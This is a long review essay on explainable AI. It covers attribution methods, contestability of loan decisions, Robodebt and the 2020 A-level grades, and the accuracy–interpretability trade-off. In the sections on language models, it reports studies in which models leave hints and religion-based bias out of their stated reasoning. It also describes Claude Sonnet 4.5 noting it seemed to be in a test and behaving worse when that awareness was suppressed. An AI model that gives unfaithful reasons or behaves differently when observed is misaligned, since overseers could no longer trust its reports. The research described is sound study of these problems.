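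The 2026 paper *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* reports such a test on 150 cases. For a model of mobile prices, SHAP and LIME both scored 0.980, and random order scored 0.666. For a model of retail orders, SHAP scored 0.390 and random order 0.325, so SHAP's ranking was only slightly better than chance. The test checks only the order of the inputs, so a letter that correctly ranked an applicant's missed payment first would pass even if it was badly wrong about how much the payment mattered.

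*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME using groups of models that predict about equally well. On Californian house prices, each method failed the faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Rank correlations, which are about 0 for random attributions and 1 for perfect ones, were 0.63 and 0.71 for housing but only 0.29 and 0.31 for wine. The paper attributes the difference to the wine data's 11 correlated chemical measurements. Credit files probably contain correlated measurements too, since income, age and years at an address tend to rise together.

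Attributions can also change for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) computed thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations on American census data and found that sorting numerical inputs into bands changed the attributions, while LIME's measure of fit stayed almost constant. This weakens Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion of reporting the fit to users, who would have seen a reassuring number before and after the explanation changed.

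Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of choosing.

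*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these disagreements are only apparent. Methods with different baselines or different ways of altering inputs compute different quantities, so their results need not match. This is correct, and the applicant's −3.5, −4 and −5 are each right answers to slightly different questions. But the point helps an engineer more than it helps her, because her letter will contain one number, probably without the question it answers. The same paper cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties, so a better algorithm will not remove the problem entirely. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, no method was best in every setting.

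The type of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions but were of different types, such as linear models and decision trees. Their attributions differed systematically under both SHAP and LIME. Each explanation might still be faithful to its own model, since two models can agree about every real applicant and differ on the artificial ones that these methods create. But a refused applicant would then get different "main reasons" from two lenders who would make the same decision about her and everyone like her.

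### Whether the decision was wrong

A faithful explanation may still not tell the applicant whether the lender should have refused her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, three researchers based in Munich and Tübingen, argue this with a set of proofs. They distinguish:

- the decision the lender would make if it knew whether she would repay
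- the decision her true details warrant, given how much risk the lender has chosen to accept
- the decision the model made, using an estimated risk and the details on file

If the model's decision differs from either of the other two, she can challenge it using the lender's own standards, without persuading the lender to adopt new ones.

The usual hope is that people will notice an error when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that common sense is right, and work out what follows.

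Suppose a counterfactual shows that an applicant who was refused a loan on €20,000 a year would have got it on €20,100. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the person on €20,100.

Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances, which seems backwards. If LIME's fitted rule is close enough to the model, the model's risk estimates must be wrong for some applications similar to hers. But those errors might not change any decision. A lender that refuses everyone above a 20% risk will refuse her whether the model estimates her risk at 35% or 40%.

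Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a short rule that guarantees, or nearly guarantees, the model's decision. In each case the conflict proves that the model makes an error somewhere among applications similar to the applicant's. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence about her own case. They think one variant of Shapley values does even worse, because it relies on the model's answers to applications very unlike hers.

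Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people other kinds of evidence. The lender could train 100 equally defensible models that differ only in choices such as the random seed. If 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer the model it picked, it has little basis for confidence in the refusal. People could also correct a mistaken entry and rerun the model, or submit facts that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this.

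Their conclusion concerns what it takes to overturn a decision. An odd-looking explanation might sometimes meet Huang and Grote's lower threshold, a serious possibility of error that triggers a review. But this applicant only needs to learn that her file shows a missed payment, and a plain list of the data the lender used would tell her that, with no risk of a wrong attribution misleading her.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

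In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul compared how well ten methods suit the Act's duties to explain. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted each property by how strongly they judged each provision to require it. For Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68. SHAP also came first for technical documentation (Article 11), instructions (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). LIME scored 1 out of 5 for stability and no higher than 3 on any property.

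These scores are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then checked them against the literature and changed every one. They say the results do not prove legal compliance and the scores are meaningful only for comparing methods. The ranking held under moderate changes to the legal weights, but they did not report varying the scores, which are more doubtful than the weights. They gave exact SHAP values a 5 and LIME a 2 on each of two criteria, leaving out irrelevant inputs and including relevant ones. But LIME did as well as SHAP or slightly better in the housing and wine tests, so a lender should still test SHAP on its own model even though it ranked first.

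### Language models that state their reasons

A lender could instead have a language model assess applications and write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. This reads much more like a loan officer's explanation than a table of attributions does, but it may leave out the factor that decided the outcome.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows why it chose an answer, researchers often plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models do. In another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time,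 and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test 41,832 times on 12 models with public weights. The rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A customer would normally see the final answer, so a lender that wanted to account for a model's decision would have to keep the reasoning too.

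These percentages depend on how acknowledgement is counted. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automated detection methods to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects to the test itself, arguing that failing to mention a hint does not prove that reasoning is unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Allowing models to write more raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper does not claim that stated reasoning is always faithful.

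An omission is still a problem, whatever its cause, for a forum that wants to know whether a forbidden factor influenced a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and loans. They submitted pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own. Newer models may do better or worse,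 but a regulator can repeat this test on each of them.

Whoever configures a model can also change the kind of reasons it gives. In August 2026, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, trained versions of three small models on advice that either followed or broke everyday norms of fairness. They then gave them dilemmas, such as whether to reveal favouritism at work. With no special instructions, the original LLaMA model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles, while the norm-breaking version appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85% of the responses that human coders examined. When a prompt told it to value honesty and fairness, the norm-breaking version cited moral principles every time. A prompt pushing the other way moved the original model to 85% self-interest. (The coders read only about 20 responses for each combination of model and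 prompt, and the effect of training was weaker in the Qwen model.)

The norm-breaking models also produced the most explicit and internally consistent accounts. Nguyen and colleagues worry that people will find these harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones. They defend studying such rationales even if the reasons are made up afterwards, because Bovens's forum judges the account it receives, and because a rationale may help to trace bad behaviour back to the training data. An auditor who has the training data and the prompts could sensibly use rationales this way, but a customer who has only the letter cannot tell a principled model from an unprincipled one with a well-written prompt.

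### What an approximation is good for

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept much of this. Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for one too complex to understand, so it has to leave something out. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, an approximation only has to be good enough for a stated purpose.

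The best-supported use of explanation methods is helping developers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism and was right in 94% of test cases. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. A developer can see this fault without knowing the exact weights, and can confirm it by removing the headers and retraining the program. Auditors can similarly use attributions to choose which inputs to alter in test applications, then use the test results, rather than the attributions, as evidence.

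A lender can defensibly use attributions to rank the main reasons in a customer's letter if it has tested the method on its own model and states the reference group. The housing and wine results suggest that the method would pass this test for some lenders and fail it for others. The evidence does not support quoting exact point values from an approximation, or treating a low attribution for sex or religion as proof that the trait had no effect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that people can also manipulate explanations to make a model look fairer than it is, so a lender's own explanations should not be enough to clear it of discrimination.

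The lender can often explain its decision to the refused applicant without approximating the model. It can rerun the model with changed inputs and tell her that she would have scored 9 without the missed payment, and 8 after two more years at her address. Both statements are exactly true of the model, however complex it is, and she can act on either.

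## Would publishing the whole model be enough?

A refused applicant may not trust a lender's account of its own model, especially if the account comes from an approximation of that model. Publishing the code, parameters and training data seems to solve this problem, because people could check the model themselves instead of relying on what the lender chose to explain.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that publishing the whole model would be enough. They argue that people tend to equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it, and they list ten limits of transparency. For example, disclosure may come at the wrong time, or people may see a system without understanding it. The strongest limit is that transparency can be disconnected from power, so that people see a wrong and can't make anyone stop. Earlier publication would fix bad timing, and a better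 explanation might fix a lack of understanding, but a lender could publish a model that everyone understood and still ignore every complaint about it.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. This is true but probably too weak, because an audience can only object, whereas a forum can impose consequences. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for almost three years despite a large and very critical audience.

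### Robodebt

The Australian welfare-debt system that Vredenburgh discusses, popularly called Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used no machine learning. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid her over a whole year. If she did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

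Some invented figures show how this creates a debt. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150 in that fortnight. She works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What the system assumed |
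|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the system finds a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing. It could then add a 10% penalty.

Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports a similar case from his investigation as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he was out of work. The department told him he owed $3,777.43, then cut the debt to zero after he supplied more information about his income. According to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million of it.

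Officials had reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 departmental analysis in which just over 95% of debts based on averaging differed from the figures staff had worked out by hand. A government lawyer advised the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet.

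The public found out about the false debts soon after the full launch in September 2016. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, that later reconstructed what happened. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced false debts, and over the next weeks the media reported many examples. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government kept using averaging until 19 November 2019.

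During those years several people and institutions understood the method but could not, or did not, stop it. Ms D, another of Glenn's cases, had payslips and a diary of her hours, and suspected that the department had averaged her income. She asked for a reassessment online and received a text message at 2 a.m. upholding the original decision. A specialist cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21 only after she had handed in her payslips and asked again. Vredenburgh is right that people could use publicity about the method to correct mistakes, but they also needed old payslips and an official willing to read them. Payslips could be hard to get if the employer had gone out of business, as Mr S's had.

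Glenn had much better access to the system than Ms D. He examined its business rules, described averaging openly and criticised the department's letters for failing to explain it. But he said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. The commission found that he had chosen not to question in his report whether the law allowed averaging, and that ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An expert can confirm that software follows its rules without asking whether the rules are legal, and an institution can then cite that finding as if it settled the legal question.

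Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did address the legal question. In several cases they set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those people's debts, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

Two lawsuits in the Federal Court ended the practice. In the first, the government recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes the second, which concerned Deanna Amato. The department had sent letters to her old address, claimed $2,754 from her and seized her tax refund. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded in November, and the court declared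 that her debt had no valid basis. Investigating individuals took much longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) gathered evidence from more than 40 witnesses about the conduct of six people, and reported more than nine years after the method became a public scandal.

Johnson describes the usual case for transparency as the belief that people behave better when they have to act in full view. Robodebt is strong evidence against relying on that belief, because ministers attacked the people who complained even though the method was in full view.

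The government was never fully transparent. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the department withheld its 2014 analysis and legal advice. The most damaging secrets were about what officials knew, and publishing the analysis and advice might well have ended the scheme earlier. But full disclosure of a model would not have included those documents, since they are not code, parameters or training data.

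### The 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel them in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, developed a formula to replace them. It combined each school's past results, its students' earlier exam results and teachers' rankings of the students.

Suppose that in past years 10% of a school's entrants in history got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. Leaving aside the adjustment for earlier exam results, a class of 20 would get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If five students in this year's class would have earned an A, those ranked third to fifth still get Bs. They can follow the whole calculation, but they have no exam in which to prove it wrong.

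Ofqual published the method in a technical report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day students received their grades. By Pamuk's account, almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One reason was that Ofqual used teachers' own grades for very small classes, where past results are a poor guide. Those grades tended to be more generous, and private schools had more small classes.

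This illustrates Ananny and Crawford's point about timing. If the formula had been published before results day, outsiders could have tested it and argued for changes. Publishing it on the day itself, while universities were filling their places, mainly helped people explain a harm that had already happened.

Protests followed, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students received the higher of the calculated grade and the grade their teachers had submitted. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education left their posts.

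Pamuk thinks the officials' account of their aims did more to make this possible than the technical details. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether this was a mistake or a choice. Because officials had explained that they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with previous years, the public could see what the government had sacrificed for those aims and whom to blame.

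It took four days to reverse the A-level grades and almost three years to end Robodebt's income averaging. Both methods were public and simple enough to explain in a paragraph, so disclosure can explain little of the difference. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning, and they and their parents could protest together. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, many of them poor, while ministers portrayed them as undeserving. Two cases cannot prove that power made the difference, but they fit Ananny and Crawford's argument well.

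### Models with public parameters

People could understand Robodebt and the A-level formula once they knew the rules, but they can have every number in a modern AI model and still not know what rule it follows.

Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and repeat every multiplication behind an answer. In the scorecard, the number −3 belongs to "missed payments", so a reader knows what it does. But a typical parameter in a language model connects one unlabelled quantity to another, and its effect depends on many other parameters. So researchers had to use planted hints to test DeepSeek-R1's stated reasons, even though they could read every parameter.

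Most developers who publish a model's parameters withhold its training data, so this is not quite full disclosure. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the data and code for its OLMo models, which lets researchers search the data for a passage that a model repeats. But they still can't fully explain how training on that data produced the parameters behind a particular answer.

Publishing a whole model would give outsiders no more than its developer already has. Anthropic has the code, parameters and training data of its Claude models, and it employs specialists to study them. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where those specialists publish their research, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

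The specialists work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's many unsolved problems. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team was shifting its focus away from explaining neural networks completely. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team would concentrate on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Neel Nanda describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

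Partial tools are already useful. Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for some of its model monitors. For one version, Anthropic researchers trained language models to answer plain-language questions about their own internal activity. Researchers can also change a model's internal activity. Nanda discusses a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this, the model behaved worse in some cases.

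An auditor could use the same approach on a language model that assesses loans. Suppose a tool finds activity linked to religion while the model reads an application, but the model's stated reasons don't mention religion. The auditor could suppress that activity, rerun the application and see whether the decision changes. This would answer a specific question without a complete explanation of the model. The auditor would need to run this test because the text these tools produce is a kind of post-hoc explanation and can be wrong. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

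### How much disclosure was necessary

Some disclosure was still necessary, since Amato's lawyers could not have challenged averaging if nobody had known about it. But one sentence describing the method was enough for their purpose. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, saw the problem without needing the source code. He told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought at the time that the government couldn't possibly have done it.

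The same sentence in the first letters might have prevented many of the false debts. The letters asked people to confirm their income, and many did so because the annual total was correct, without realising that the system would average it. By late January 2017, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system.

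Some of Robodebt's other faults would have been hard to find without examining the software. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. People might notice that their own figures were wrong, but an expert would need the code to find the cause and identify everyone affected. A Spanish court recognised a similar need in its BOSCO ruling. However, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues have argued that reading source code is often not enough to check what a system did.

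The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended disclosure alongside powers to act on it. It wanted government websites to explain automated decisions in plain language, and agencies to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also called for a clear route to review and asked the government to consider a body with power to audit automated systems. To address the secrets that mattered most in this case, it recommended that officials be required to attach legal advice to new proposals for Cabinet and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions.

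The A-level grades alone would have revealed much of the gap between private and state schools. The published method was more useful for assigning responsibility, because it connected the gap to Ofqual's decision about small classes.

Publishing a model's parameters lets researchers test it without the developer's permission and keep a copy that the developer cannot quietly change, which is valuable even if nobody understands the model. A refused loan applicant may not learn much about her own case from the public copy, though, because a lender can retrain the model on its own customers' records and then refuse someone the public copy would have approved.

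## Does requiring explanation cost accuracy, and should accuracy win?

A lender whose model nobody can follow could switch to a simpler one that people can follow. The usual objection is that simpler models make more mistakes, so a refused applicant would get her explanation, but the lender would wrongly turn down other people. By the same argument, a simpler medical model would miss some patients' diagnoses. Cordasco and Véliz showed how such a conflict could arise in open-ended decisions, but how often it does depends on the data.

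### Near-best models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim mainly concerns tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files. When such data is properly prepared, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex models and simple ones.

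One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida, which predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
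- the person has more than three prior offences

The two models make both kinds of mistake at similar rates. This is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, since Rudin says COMPAS would be interpretable too if its owner published it. But short models do leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Anyone can also see that the short model counts being a young man against a defendant, and object to it.

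Rudin also has a theoretical argument. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of near-best models, which they call the Rashomon set after a film whose characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If F is the collection of models under consideration and f* is the one with the lowest error on the training data, the set is

{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

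where ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model that is wrong up to 21% of the time belongs to the set.

When the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose that a proportion r of all the models are near-best, and that N of the models are simple and lie scattered among the others as if somebody had drawn them at random. The chance that at least one simple model is near-best is then about

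1 − (1 − r)^N

The chance that at least one of 500 simple models is near-best is over 99% if one model in a hundred is near-best, but about 5% if one in ten thousand is.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random. Their more realistic argument is that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. For example, a curve with many small wiggles usually has a smoother curve close to it. If every curve that close to the wiggly one performs nearly as well as the best, the smoother one does too.

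*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin 2025) attributes the large size of the set to noise, meaning that people with the same recorded facts have different outcomes. Of the 100 applicants with a score of 4, 30 would fail to repay. If all 100 had identical files, even the most complex model would have to treat them alike and would be wrong about at least 30. Extra complexity mostly fits accidents in the training data, and many different models perform about equally well.

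Some practitioners have found that simple models can match complex ones. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the American company Fair Isaac. He tried many ways of making a scorecard more complex, and none improved it. On the same data, the scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin's own work on New York's power grid led her to think that interpretability can even increase accuracy. Algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but engineers who could read the simple models pointed out faults in the data, and fixing these helped much more.

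The theory doesn't guarantee that any particular lender has a large set of near-best models, and finding a simple model in that set can take a lot of computation. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard methods, since similar results across them are a sign that the set is large. The theory also allows the simple model's error to be up to ε higher, and how much extra error is acceptable depends on how errors affect people.

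### Pneumonia and asthma

A simple model can reveal a fault that an accuracy score hides. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The best model, a neural network, ranked a patient who died as a greater risk than one who survived 86% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the scorecard does, did so 77% of the time.

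But a third model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that made them low-risk. The researchers had to assume that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned, so they used logistic regression instead.

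Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the pneumonia data. This kind of model fits a separate curve for each input and adds the results, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs. Their model was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and a doctor could find the asthma term and remove it. Testing the neural network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

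### How large the gap is

Older comparisons mostly found small differences in accuracy between simple and complex models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), combinations of many models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models.

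In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treated interpretability mathematically, as a restriction on which models a developer may choose. There is no general rule for whether this restriction raises or lowers accuracy, because the effect depends on which models are permitted. If they include one close to the best, the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly, and it can even improve accuracy by preventing the developer from fitting noise. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy is larger.

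Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) questioned the other half of the supposed trade-off, that simpler models are easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, they tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output. People sometimes understood opaque models as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and extra information could confuse them. A lender could therefore give up accuracy for a simple model without making its customers better informed.

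Additive models have done well in more recent comparisons. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network that matched opaque models on some datasets and fell slightly behind the best of them on another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do worse when the effect of one input depends on several others, though they remain competitive on small tables.

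The broadest evidence comes from a public benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. Researchers can keep adding new methods, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list the standings of 99 of them. One column gives each method's "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for a single dataset as

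(method's error − best method's error) ÷ method's error × 100%

If a method has an error of 0.20 and the best method has 0.16, the figure is 20%. The benchmark averages this figure over all the datasets, and lower is better.

| Method, in its tuned version where there is one | Can people follow it? | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 35% |
| Explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model | Largely | 21% |
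| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | No | 18% |
| LimiX-2, a recent foundation model for tables | No | 3% |

The explainable boosting machine comes close to XGBoost, which until recently was a standard choice for this kind of data. Based on the benchmark's ratings, XGBoost would still do better on about two datasets in three.

Foundation models for tables have changed the comparison. Developers train these large neural networks on many tables, and the networks then make predictions on a new one without further training. The ratings imply that LimiX-2 would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of datasets. Rudin's claim that neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems now looks too strong for tables in general. It might still be true of the noisiest tables, because noise limits how much even the best method can improve predictions, and the large gains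 may come from less noisy tasks.

These figures are relative improvements, so they don't show how many people a lender would misjudge. Cutting an error rate from 1% to 0.8% is a 20% improvement but affects only two people in a thousand. Erickson and colleagues also left out data that changes over time, as a lender's data does. Choosing an interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas generally did best. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will repay, the paper found no stable ranking and no reliable way to know in advance which method would do best.

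With images and text, the gap is much larger. Unlike an income figure, a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful scorecard for pixels. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate both fields. She attributes this to how little noise these problems contain. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more powerful model can keep improving. She and others have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of familiar ones, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such networks can match the accuracy of unrestricted ones. They show which examples they relied on, but nobody could work through one by hand, as they could with a scorecard.

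Rudin has suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The stricter rule would exclude fewer models now than in 2018, because a company could often point to a foundation model with a slightly better score. The weaker rule seems more useful, since regulators could see how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an interpretable model.

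### The case for tested reliability

A small difference in accuracy can matter a great deal. Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill. A model that detects 95% of cases would miss 50 people, while an interpretable model that detects 90% would miss 100. Choosing the interpretable model so that everyone could have an explanation would leave 50 more ill people undiagnosed.

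Harms like this are central to the argument of Alex London, the philosopher Taylor cites on unexplained medical recommendations. He concludes that where doctors don't know why a treatment works, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients for no good reason. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a related view, *computational reliabilism*, which holds that doctors don't need to examine a system's inner workings to justifiably believe its results, if the process behind them "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results".

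Durán and Jongsma's standard of reliability requires more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that it also covers how developers specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether the system fits what experts know. A model that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts have good reason to think that face shape does not indicate criminality.

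Maya Krishnan considers three reasons for demanding interpretability and finds each of them wanting:

- *Justification.* A decision-maker may want grounds for believing an output. Krishnan replies that a reliable process already supplies them.
- *Discrimination.* People may want to check a model for bias. Krishnan replies that an investigator can compare outcomes between groups and correct a bias without understanding the model.
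- *Disagreement.* A doctor may need to know what to do when the model contradicts her. Krishnan replies that it is enough to know which facts the model considered.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, nor any trend towards one. They found a compelling case against letting opaque systems act alone, but not against using opaque tools in general. They say critics often argue as if a doctor who uses an opaque tool must rely on nothing else.

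One objection is that a drug trial transfers to new settings better than a test of an AI model does. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital produced many images that it could not grade. Rudin describes a failure that was harder to notice. A neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which described the type of machine, not the patient's body.

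London could reasonably answer that hospitals should test models where they intend to use them, but the kind of test matters. In the pneumonia case, reading the asthma rule was safer than running a trial that let the model decide where to treat patients. Such a trial might have exposed the rule, but only after some asthma patients had gone home.

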